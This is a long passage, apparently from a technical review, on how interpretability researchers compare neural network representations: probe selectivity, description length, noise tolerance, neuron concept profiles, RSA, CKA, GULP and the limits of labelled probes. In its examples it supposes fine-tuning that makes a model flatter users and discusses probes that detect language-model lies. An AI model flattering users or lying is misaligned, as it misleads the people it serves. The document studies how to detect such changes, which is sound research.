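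These measures rank the two layers differently. Selectivity, calculated from the accuracies in the table, is 5.6 points for the first layer and 7.9 for the second, so it favours the second layer, while code length favours the first. Code length reflects how easily a probe learns the real tags, and selectivity reflects how much worse the probe does when it can only memorise. A researcher comparing how well the layers represent parts of speech has to decide which of these matters before choosing a measure. Code length seems closer to that question because it is computed on the real labels alone.

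Code length is also more reliable than small differences in accuracy. In her summary of the work, Voita (2020) reports that which of ELMo's two layers was more accurate depended on the random seed used to train the probe. The layers scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Code lengths clearly distinguished the layers across five seeds and were also stable across ten probe settings.

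A second way to calculate the length, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights along with the labels. A weight takes fewer bits the less precisely it has to be known. Voita and Titov fitted probes to minimise this total, using a method that removes unneeded neurons. For real tasks, only 33 to 75 neurons remained in the probe's second and third layers, while probes for random tags kept many more. The code length was 85 kilobits for ELMo's first layer and 103 for its second, and the online code gave the same order.

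Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. Earlier work had found that accuracy barely distinguished trained networks from random ones unless the probe had little training data. On seven tasks, the random network had longer codes. Relative to the word vectors alone, the random layers shortened the code by at most half as much as the trained ones. The random network's two layers had identical code lengths, while the trained network's second layer had longer codes than its first on every task.

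These results compare trained networks with random ones, which differ much more than two capable models do, so they do not show how well description length would rank capable models. Description length can also saturate. The first block adds t₁ log₂ K bits for every model, and if a probe fitted on that block already predicts the rest with confidence, the models' totals will be nearly the same. In the example above, the minimum is 100 bits. A smaller first block lowers this minimum but makes the early probes less stable. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of their data, about 950 words, but 0.1% of the 480-sentence OLMo moral dataset would be less than one sentence.

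Code lengths can be compared across models only if the dataset, the blocks and the probe's training procedure are the same. Even then, a probe on longer activation vectors has more weights to fit on the early blocks, and this may explain part of the difference in code length between models of different sizes.

### Noise tolerance

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* fits a probe as usual, adds random noise to the held-out activations and records when the probe stops working. The critical noise of a layer is

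σ* = the smallest σ on a chosen grid for which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6,

where ε is noise drawn independently for each entry of the activation h, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The preprint calls a layer with low critical noise fragile.

For a linear probe, this measures the margins. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the decision boundary can change the predicted label, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the activation's dimension. An activation with margin m therefore stays on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

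Suppose the probes for two models both score 100%, but every margin is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Noise with standard deviation σ = 3 lowers accuracy to Φ(1/3) = 63% for the first and Φ(1) = 84% for the second. Accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 3.9 times the margin, so the exact critical noise is 3.9 for the first model and 11.8 for the second.

A coarse grid can hide this difference. The preprint first used the values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recorded 10 for any layer that never fell below 60%. The first model in the example falls below 60% at 10, and the second is still at 62% there, so both would be recorded as 10. The preprint later added 30 and 100 to the grid, and with these the two models would be recorded as 10 and 30. An addendum to the preprint uses a calculation from the margins, which needs no grid.

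According to the preprint, critical noise reflects redundancy as well as margin, since a property stored in many directions should survive noise in any one of them. With a linear probe, redundancy affects critical noise by increasing the margin. If four entries of the activation each carry the same signal of size 1, a probe that weights them equally has a margin of 2, twice that of a probe with one such entry. Critical noise therefore can't distinguish one strong signal from many weak ones, as the preprint acknowledges.

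On OLMo-2 1B, critical noise kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off at about 95%. These are the values for the moral-content probe on the extended grid:

| Training step | All layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
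| 36,000 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

It looks as if the representation became sturdier until about step 10,000 and then grew more fragile, with the late layers always much more robust than the early ones. (Part of the initial rise is built in, because a layer whose clean accuracy is already below 60% gets the lowest value on the grid.)

The preprint then found that most of this pattern comes from the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in a layer also doubles the margins and the critical noise, but it doesn't change accuracy or make the layer represent anything better. In OLMo, the typical size of an activation's entries grows about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in the early layers to around 1.0 in the late ones, so the same amount of noise disturbs an early layer much more than a late one.

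To correct for this, the preprint rescaled the activations of each layer at each checkpoint to the same typical size, refitted the probes and repeated the test. Before rescaling, late layers tolerated roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones over most of training. After rescaling, they tolerated about twice as much, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints noise tolerance no longer rose consistently from early to late layers. The remaining twofold difference may not be real robustness either, because rescaling equalises the size of the activations but not the directions in which they vary.

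Rescaling also removed most of the change in critical noise over training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the raw average fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled average went from 13.8 to 15.0, so this probe's rescaled noise tolerance was nearly as flat as its accuracy. On the harder task, where the moral content depends on context, the raw average fell from 6.6 to 1.8 and the rescaled one rose from 4.1 to 5.9. The preprint calls this flat too, although it is an increase of more than 40%.

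The preprint recommends rescaled values for comparing layers but treats raw values as safe for comparing checkpoints at the same layer. Its own results cast doubt on this. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw critical noise fell at least threefold in the early, middle and late layers. Rescaling did not preserve those declines. The size of the activations therefore probably changed during training, so comparisons between checkpoints need rescaling too, and comparisons between models from different developers need it even more. An addendum to the preprint applied rescaling to three fine-tuned copies of OLMo with equal probe accuracy, and a small difference in noise tolerance remained.

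### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam proposes an alternative to the probe, the calibrated concept profile, which uses no classifier and describes how strongly each neuron responds to a concept. The neurons are the units in the middle of the network's processing blocks, and each neuron outputs one number per token. OpenCoder-1.5B has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons, so a profile is a list of 147,456 numbers.

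To compute one, Wilam generates three sets of prompts. Sets A and B are the two that the OpenCoder probes had to tell apart, such as real "for" loops and the same word out of its role. Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular construct. In all three, names, nesting, length and surrounding code occur at the rates found in about 250,000 public Python files. The profile's entry for a neuron is

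average of (x − μ)/s over set A − average of (x − μ)/s over set B.

Here x is the neuron's output at the first token of the construct, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of its output in set C at the same kind of token in the same fifth of the prompt. Suppose a neuron's average output is 3.4 on loops and 1.0 on the same word used in another role, and s is 1.2 in both cases. Its entry is then 2.0, meaning that its average output is two standard deviations higher on loops than on the word alone.

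Wilam draws sets A and B twice, with the same basic code patterns but different names and surroundings, and calculates a profile from each draw. The distance between the two profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them, so d is 0 if they point in the same direction. This distance is the unit for all other comparisons, since it is the amount by which a profile moves when only the incidental details change. Before reading any results, Wilam also checked that the profiles were not a product of the arithmetic. On 31 constructs, real profiles were typically about 11 times as large as nearly all of those calculated with the labels of A and B shuffled.

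The profiles distinguished checkpoints that probes could not. Between the first two saved checkpoints, 1,000 training steps apart, the median profile moved by 8.56 units. By step 20,000 it was still moving by 3.56 units per 1,000 steps. Of the 169 constructs Wilam followed, only the Python value None ever moved by less than one unit between neighbouring checkpoints. Probe accuracy was saturated throughout this period.

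Profiles can also measure how similar two concepts are. A probe separates "for" in a loop from "for" in a comprehension almost perfectly at every trained checkpoint, which shows that the model distinguishes them but not how much they have in common. Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest entries in each concept's profile and found that about a quarter of them were the same. Two random sets of that size would share 5%, while the sets from two draws of the loop prompts share 87%.

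Switching these neurons off shows whether the model uses them, which probe accuracy cannot do. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes a following token, Wilam set the top 5% of neurons to zero and measured how much more this raised the loss on that token than zeroing a random 5% did. The median extra loss was 0.06 after 1,000 steps, 0.25 after 20,000 and 0.40 at the end of pretraining. The neurons that respond to a construct therefore came to affect the output more while probe accuracy hardly changed. This is probably the most informative result of the four methods, though it rests on few constructs and the effect varied widely between them.

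Wilam points out that the unit of distance makes distances look larger than they should. Both draws use the same eight code patterns per construct, so the unit leaves out the variation that other patterns would cause. Changing the proportions in the mix of names and surroundings moved the median profile by 2.34 units, not far below the 3.56 units for 1,000 training steps. Comparisons between checkpoints partly avoid this problem because every checkpoint gets the same prompts.

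Whether a response appears to grow or shrink also depends on the units. The neurons' ordinary variation shrank over training, so the standardised profile grew for 144 of the 169 constructs, while the raw response shrank for 148. Wilam therefore measures size in raw units, the opposite of the remedy for critical noise. Neither choice is neutral, so a claim that a response became stronger or weaker during training should include the units.

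A profile can also change without the model getting better at anything, since the same ability may shift to other neurons. Profiles suit comparisons within a single architecture, because a given neuron in OpenCoder has no counterpart in a model with different layers. They can follow one model through its training, but unlike unsaturated accuracy, they cannot rank models from different developers. So far, Wilam has tested the method on one model and one programming language.

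### The labels stay the same

All four methods start from inputs already sorted by a chosen property. Selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones, and description length counts the bits needed to send labels that annotators assigned. Critical noise requires a probe that has been fitted to labels. Wilam's prompts cover 188 Python constructs, selected by a fixed rule before the model was run, and the method can detect responses only to those constructs. A neuron that responds to none of them may respond to something the prompts do not contain.

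These measurements therefore add detail about a property that a researcher has already chosen to look for. A researcher testing whether a model represents grammaticality can also learn how many examples a probe needs to find it, how much noise it survives and which neurons respond to it. These measurements do not reveal a change that nobody thought to label. At most, such a change might affect the measurement of a related property, and the researcher would know that something had changed but not what.

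## How different representations can earn the same probe score

Two models can have equal probe scores even if their activations differ a lot, because researchers normally fit a new probe to each model, and the fitting can cancel the difference. This can happen at 75% accuracy as well as at 99%, so a harder test set, the usual remedy for saturation, may not help. Other measures compare activations without a probe or labels and can detect some of the differences that fitting hides.

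### Fitting cancels an invertible linear map

Suppose that for every input, model 2's activation is the same linear map of model 1's:

h₂ = A h₁.

The matrix A can rotate the activations, stretch or shrink them in some directions, and mix their entries. It has to be invertible, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. If w is a probe on model 1, then v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw is a probe on model 2 that gives every input the same score:

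v·h₂ = wᵀA⁻¹A h₁ = w·h₁.

In the example from the first section, the activation (1.2, 0.4) had a score of 1.5 with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Let A turn (x, y) into (x + y, 2y). Model 2's activation is then (1.6, 0.8), the matching weights are v = (2, −1.5), and the score is still 2 × 1.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.5. Applying w to model 2 without refitting would give 1.9. If the activations also differ by a fixed shift, changing b compensates for it. Every probe on one model has a matching probe on the other that gives the same scores, so the best probe performs equally well on both models for any property and any test set.

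The usual penalty on large weights makes the match less exact. Here v has length 2.5 and w has length 2.24, so the penalty is slightly larger for model 2's probe. If A shrank one direction a hundredfold, the probe would need weights a hundred times as large along it, and a strong penalty could prevent that. With a penalty, the match is certain only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, see this invariance as a virtue because the coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. They consider two models that have linear output layers and final activations of equal length, and that produce the same output scores on every input. Under two mild conditions, exactly one invertible linear map converts one model's final activations into the other's. The activations must span all dimensions, and the output layers must ignore none of them.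 A second theorem covers models whose outputs agree only approximately. At the final layer, linear probes therefore rightly treat two models that behave identically as the same.

Two models can behave quite differently even if their activations differ only by an invertible map, because the researcher refits the probe to the changed activations but nothing refits the model's later layers. If fine-tuning multiplied the activations along one direction in a middle layer by ten and left the later layers unchanged, a refitted probe could score exactly as before even though the model's output changed a great deal.

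Representations can also differ in directions that the probes don't use. Ten probes on activations with 4,096 entries use at most ten directions, so a difference confined to the other 4,086 leaves all ten scores unchanged. Lee and Kondor call such directions probe-invisible.

### Two kinds of representation behind a successful probe

An invertible map can change how much of the activation's variance a property accounts for. Suppose a sentence's sentiment s and formality f are uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. Model 1's activation is (√0.9 s, √0.1 f) and model 2's is (√0.1 s, √0.9 f), so the map from model 1 to model 2 divides the first entry by three and multiplies the second by three. A probe recovers sentiment perfectly from both models, although sentiment accounts for 90% of the variance in model 1 and only 10% in model 2.

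Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful probe is compatible with two different kinds of representation. They define a linear world model as one in which the labelled factors account for most of the variance in the activations. In a kernel machine, the activations are a rich nonlinear expansion of the input, and the labelled factors are only a few of the many things a linear rule can recover from them.

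A kernel machine doesn't need training. A linear rule over enough random nonlinear functions of the input can approximate almost any smooth target. This also works for new inputs, unlike Cover's result, which is about separating training points. In a simulation with two hidden factors, Kutluozen and colleagues found that an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough for a probe to recover both almost perfectly.

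They propose three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards, from the factors to the activations:

R²(reverse) = 1 − (variance of the activations that the factors leave unexplained) / (total variance).

The variance explained by sentiment is 0.9 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. A single factor can explain at most the variance along the direction in which the activations vary most, which is 0.9 in both models. Sentiment therefore reaches 100% of the maximum in model 1 and 11% in model 2. The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures the extent to which the leading directions of variation are linear functions of the factors. The third tests a probe under conditions it was not fitted on, such as a different visual style.

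In the simulation at a width of 1,024 units, probes recovered the factors perfectly whether or not the network had been trained. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 after ordinary training and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights. The results were less extreme on real vision models. DINOv3-B/16, a widely used image model, processed cartoon scenes in which 12 numbers set the positions of people and animals. Probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. When a probe fitted on one drawing style was tested on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

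In the DINOv3 family, probes explained a larger share of position variance in larger models, rising from 0.855 in the smallest of three to 0.914 in the largest, but reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Positions take up a smaller part of the larger model's activations, but a researcher looking only at the probe scores would conclude that it represents them more prominently.

A low reverse predictivity is harder to interpret. A general-purpose model has to represent many things besides object positions, and Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect such models to be linear world models. On two standard image benchmarks, the trained model had better probe scores than an untrained copy but lower reverse predictivity. Variance also doesn't measure influence, because model 2's next layer could multiply the sentiment entry by three. All three diagnostics need labels, as do selectivity and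 description length.

### When the wrong model fits best

The more flexible a fit is, the more differences between representations it can compensate for. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often this leads researchers to pick the wrong vision model as the best match for human perception. In their task, people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. Researchers fit a linear map to each model's activations so that distances between the transformed activations predict people's choices, then treat the model that predicts best as the most human-like.

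Avitan and Golan tested this method on synthetic judgements, for which they knew the source model. They first fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements and adjusted each model's randomness so that its simulated answers varied as much as people's do. In each simulation, one model generated the judgements, and all 20, including the source, were candidates to explain them. They fitted a new map for each candidate and used it to predict judgements about images left out of the fitting. The method succeeded if the source predicted best. They ran 30 random draws for each of the 20 sources, or 600 simulations, at every dataset size.

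Guessing would identify the source model 5% of the time. The method identified it in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand judgements, fewer than half with 100,000, and still fewer than 80% with 4.2 million. Even on the easier question of whether the source had learned from labels, from images alone or from images with captions, it was right in only 73.7% of cases. The errors were also systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated.

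Avitan and Golan found two causes of the failures. Source models were harder to identify if fitting them to human judgements had greatly changed the distances between their activations, and if their activations varied in many directions after the fit. Differences in the number of fitted parameters don't explain the failures, because reducing every model to 500 features did not help.

Another model can predict a source's answers better than the source itself does, because the fit has to recover the right map from noisy judgements, and its penalty pulls the map towards leaving the activations unchanged apart from their overall scale. This puts a source that needs a large change at a disadvantage against a model that needs only a small one, which is probably why the size of the change mattered. Simpler maps made the source easier to identify but predicted human judgements less well.

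These figures don't carry over directly to linear probes. For a model with 1,000 features, the fitted map has a million parameters and a probe has 1,001, so a probe is much less able to compensate for differences between models. The study also covers only one task, with noisy human answers. Still, on the real human data, the most flexible fit brought several models close to the highest achievable accuracy and no single model was best, much like the saturated probes described earlier.

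### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers can avoid fitting by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, does this in four steps, whose core *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes:

1. Choose a set of N inputs.
2. Run them through both models and store the activations at a chosen layer.
3. For each model separately, calculate the distance between the activations of every pair of inputs, which gives an N × N table.
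4. Compare the two tables, for example by correlating their entries and counting each pair once.

The activations can have different lengths in the two models, because the method compares only distances. No one has to label the inputs.

Take four sentences that cover every combination of positive or negative sentiment (s = ±1) and formal or informal style (f = ±1). They form six pairs, with these squared distances in the two models from the earlier example:

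| The two sentences differ in | Number of pairs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Formality only | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Both | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The correlation across the six pairs is −0.32, so these models are quite different by RSA, although refitted probes classify sentiment and formality perfectly on both. If model 2's activations were a rotation of model 1's, all distances would match and the correlation would be 1.

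Several related measures differ in which transformations of the activations affect them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products instead of distances and is unaffected by rotations and changes in overall scale. Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations to fit the other's and measures the remaining distance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations are most strongly correlated, and is unaffected by any invertible linear map. In the example, CKA is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. CCA scores the models as identical, as the refitted probes do.

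### GULP and the gap between predictions

Distances in RSA have no direct connection to what a probe could recover. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, define a distance between models in terms of predictions. They first centre each model's activations and scale them to a total variance of 1. A task assigns a target number to every input, and the average squared target must be at most 1. For each task, they fit a ridge regression to each model, which is a linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared weights. The GULP distance is the largest typical gap between the two models' predictions on any task:

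d = max over tasks of √(average of (prediction from model 1 − prediction from model 2)²).

Because the maximum covers every bounded task, no one has to choose a property.

In the example with sentiment and formality, let λ be 0.1. Ridge regression multiplies the prediction of a feature with variance σ² by σ²/(σ² + λ). If the target is sentiment, the probe on model 1 predicts 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 times the true value, and the probe on model 2 predicts 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5 times the true value. The typical gap between their predictions is 0.40, and it is the same size in the opposite direction for formality. A target that mixes the two features can't produce a larger gap, so the GULP distance is 0.40. The distance would be zero without the penalty, because the probes on both models would predict both features perfectly. When there is a penalty, the distance is zero only if the models' activations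 differ by a rotation or reflection.

Trying every task is impossible, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues calculate the distance from covariances:

d² = tr(R₁Σ₁R₁Σ₁) + tr(R₂Σ₂R₂Σ₂) − 2 tr(R₁Σ₁₂R₂Σ₁₂ᵀ), where Rᵢ = (Σᵢ + λI)⁻¹.

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two models' activations, Σ₁₂ is the covariance between them, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example, d² = 1.06 + 1.06 − 1.80 = 0.32, so d is 0.57.

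The preprint states that this formula equals the maximum over tasks, but here the maximum is 0.40. The proof in effect uses the worst task for each input separately, while the definition requires one task for all inputs. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, and it can be loose because it adds up the squared gaps of all independent tasks. If 100 features each had a gap of 0.40, the formula would give 4.0, while the true maximum would still be 0.40.

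*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives the sample version of the formula as the squared gap, summed over inputs and averaged over tasks with random, uncorrelated targets. It also shows that CKA and CCA measure the average agreement between linear predictions from the two models, with different penalties. These label-free measures are therefore closely related to probing, but they combine a very large number of tasks, most of which mean nothing to a person.

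In experiments with 37 image classifiers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave random target values to 5,000 images and fitted ridge regressions with several penalties. For each penalty, the GULP distance with the same penalty matched the gaps between predictions better than CKA or CCA did. However, in preliminary tests, GULP did not predict performance on tasks that used logistic regression, as most probes in this field do. The penalty also affects what counts as a difference. On small digit-recognition networks, GULP with a tiny penalty grouped networks mainly by how many independent directions their activations had, while a larger penalty led it to group them by depth.

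### Tests of sensitivity and specificity

Since these measures disagree even on a two-feature example, researchers need a way to choose between them. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt propose that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of CCA that weights directions by how much they matter in the activations.

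The specificity test compared BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for training. Such models behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be close. By PWCCA, however, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least, until each similarity measure showed a change larger than the normal difference between random seeds. They then checked how far a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from its original 80%. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the directions were removed, when accuracy was 63%. Procrustes distance detected it after about 85% were removed, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%,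 with accuracy at 75%. Ding and colleagues explain that CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the largest variance, while CCA ignores variance.

Random seeds do sometimes change what a model can do, so Ding and colleagues also ran a more careful test. They measured how well each distance ranks models by the difference in their behaviour, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. These are the results for language models:

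| What varied between the models | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and removed directions | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
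| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, though no measure was best throughout. The third row, the most relevant to fine-tuning, compares 100 copies of BERT that performed about equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on misleading ones. The distances came from the ordinary sentences alone, yet they partly reflected the difference on the misleading ones. A label-free measure can therefore detect a difference in behaviour that nobody specified. But the last two rows show that this signal easily disappears when models also differ in other ways.

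Later work has added tests for measures of representational similarity but has not settled on one measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) runs 24 measures through six tests, one of which checks whether a measure separates models that rely on artificial shortcuts in their training data from models that don't. It notes that there is no general ground truth for similarity, because models can differ in many ways at once. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) reports that combining several measures distinguishes models better than any single one.

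*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions, and that using the best match among many pairs of layers inflates similarity. For image classifiers, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that measures of overall arrangement gave two models higher similarity scores on images where their predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed.

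### What a similarity score leaves out

Two models can have a high similarity score and still work differently inside. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a training objective that pushed individual neurons to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Compared with ordinary networks, the specialised ones had an RSA score of 0.961, against a baseline of 0.958, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases. But the specialised networks had more separate internal pathways for different digits, and they were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%). The effect on behaviour was small, and digit recognition is a very simple task, but the difference in internal organisation was large and neither measure detected it.

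CKA averages over many directions, so it can also hide a change that a labelled probe would easily find. Suppose a model has 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and fine-tuning replaces one of them with something unrelated. CKA between the two versions is 0.999, but a probe for the lost feature would drop from perfect accuracy to chance.

Researchers can calculate similarity measures such as CKA at each layer to find where two models differ most, as they have done for fine-tuned BERT. But this gives only one number per layer. A CKA of 0.95 between a base model and its fine-tuned version could mean that the model has learned medical vocabulary or that it has started to flatter users, so researchers need other methods to describe the change.

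## Why a probe needs a concept chosen and labelled in advance

Researchers can use a probe to describe a difference between two models in terms a person can understand, such as how clearly each one represents grammaticality. They can do this only because they chose the concept and labelled examples of it before training the probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that probing can identify only concepts researchers were already looking for.

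### Where the hypothesis enters

Suppose a researcher suspects that fine-tuning has made a model flatter its users. Before she can fit a probe, she has to choose the concept, write a labelling rule, collect examples and decide where in the model to look. Choosing flattery already leaves out other possible changes, such as the model becoming overconfident or starting to favour one brand.

The labelling rule assigns a value of the concept to every input, so it has to settle borderline cases, such as whether sincere praise for good work counts as flattery. In lie detection, the choice of rule can reverse the labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected false statements from three language models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The paper counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.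 Under a rule based on the character's beliefs, the same statement would be honest. Fitting a probe can't show which rule is right, because the probe is trained to match whatever labels it is given.

The examples with the concept and the examples without it have to be alike in every other way. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes on interpretability, warns that if most sentences about France also mention Paris, a probe for France may detect Paris instead. The remedy is to add sentences that mention France without Paris. But a researcher can balance only the properties she has thought of, so she also has to guess what else might accompany the concept.

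The researcher also has to guess which layer and token position to probe. A probe on the last token of the user's message will miss flattery that develops only while the model writes its reply. But a probe on later tokens may detect something other than the intended concept. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to test whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, and reads the activations before the answer appears. Activations after the answer also reflect how well the answer fits the question, so a probe there could detect which questions the model can answer instead of which ones it has seen.

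### The loss depends only on the chosen labels

When a researcher fits a logistic probe without a penalty, the loss falls fastest if w moves in the direction

average of (y − p) h,

where h is the activation, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The labels enter only through y. If another property is equally common in both groups, the positive examples push its weight one way and the negative examples push it back.

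Four replies can cover every combination of flattering or not (a = ±1) and formal or informal (f = ±1), with activations h = (a, f). The label y is 1 for the flattering replies and 0 for the others. The probe's weights w start at (0, 0), so its predicted probability of flattery, p, is 0.5 for every reply. The terms (y − p) h are then (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) for the two flattering replies and (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) for the other two. Their average is (0.5, 0), so only the weight for flattery grows. The formality terms also cancel at every later step, because p never comes to depend on formality.

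If fine-tuning makes the formality entry a hundred times larger, the terms still cancel, and a refitted probe has the same weights, accuracy, loss and margins as before.

In real data the balance is never exact, so a large change in an unlabelled property can add noise and lower the probe's score a little. But the researcher would see only a slightly worse flattery probe.

### Too many labellings to try

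A researcher with no hypothesis could try every possible concept only on a small set of inputs. A concept with two values labels n inputs in one of 2ⁿ ways. Swapping the two labels gives the same boundary, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ labellings to test. For 20 inputs that is about 524,000, which a computer could manage. For 100 inputs it is about 6 × 10²⁹, which would take some 20 trillion years at a billion probes per second.

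Cover's formula rules out some of these labellings for a linear probe, but with 10,000 inputs and 2,000 dimensions about 2⁷²⁰⁰ remain.

Even with unlimited computing power, trying every possible labelling of the inputs would not identify meaningful concepts, because a probe could accurately predict far too many of the labellings on new inputs. Any direction in the space of activations defines a labelling, according to whether each input scores above or below some threshold along it. Given enough training inputs, a probe can learn this labelling and predict it well on new ones. Most such directions probably correspond to nothing a person could name. Someone would still have to read the inputs on each side of the threshold and work out what they have in common, a step that labelling in advance avoids.

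A long list of named concepts is more practical. But if a researcher tests 1,000 concepts at the 5% level and none of them has changed, about 50 will appear to have changed by chance. Correcting for this requires stronger evidence for each concept. Sharkey and colleagues suggest building datasets automatically, which would make a long list less work to test, though a person or program would still have to propose the concepts.

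Neural networks may also use concepts that researchers are unlikely to think of in advance. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add the numbers and wrap around. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Probing for carried digits would have been sensible, but it would have missed this method.

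### When the labels define a different concept

Naming the right concept is not enough, because the examples may define another one. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a short calculation why accuracy can't detect this. Let T be the intended concept and N an unwanted property, each 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

Every input with T = 1 scores at least 1 on s₂, and every input with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all positive examples above all negative ones and have an AUC of 1, but s₂ also changes when only N changes.

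Klein found such mixtures in practice. One test used probes to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, trained on data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of 70 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUC of 0.998. Changing only the first names, pronouns and other gendered words in a biography moved the equivalent probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. When gender and occupation were unrelated in the training data, the average shift for the best probes was at most 8% in either direction.

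Amazon reviewers refer to themselves about equally often whether they are pleased or not. But when Klein selected training reviews in which self-reference went with one sentiment, the sentiment probes came to depend on self-reference, so the choice of examples mattered more than any natural link between the two. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly reports that concept classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

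In an extreme case, each class comes from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to require deduction, one induction and one abduction (inferring the best explanation). They ran all 750 through Qwen3-14B and trained probes to identify the type of reasoning from the activation at the last token of each question. At layer 32 of 40, accuracy was 100%.

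A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and the abductive questions have two answer options while the others have four. Leaving out the abductive questions made little difference, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each activation from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format. This doesn't follow, because including the source in the regression removes nearly all average differences between the three groups of activations, even if those differences arise because the model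 represents the three types of reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may have removed genuine signal, and leave a version without the source label to future work.

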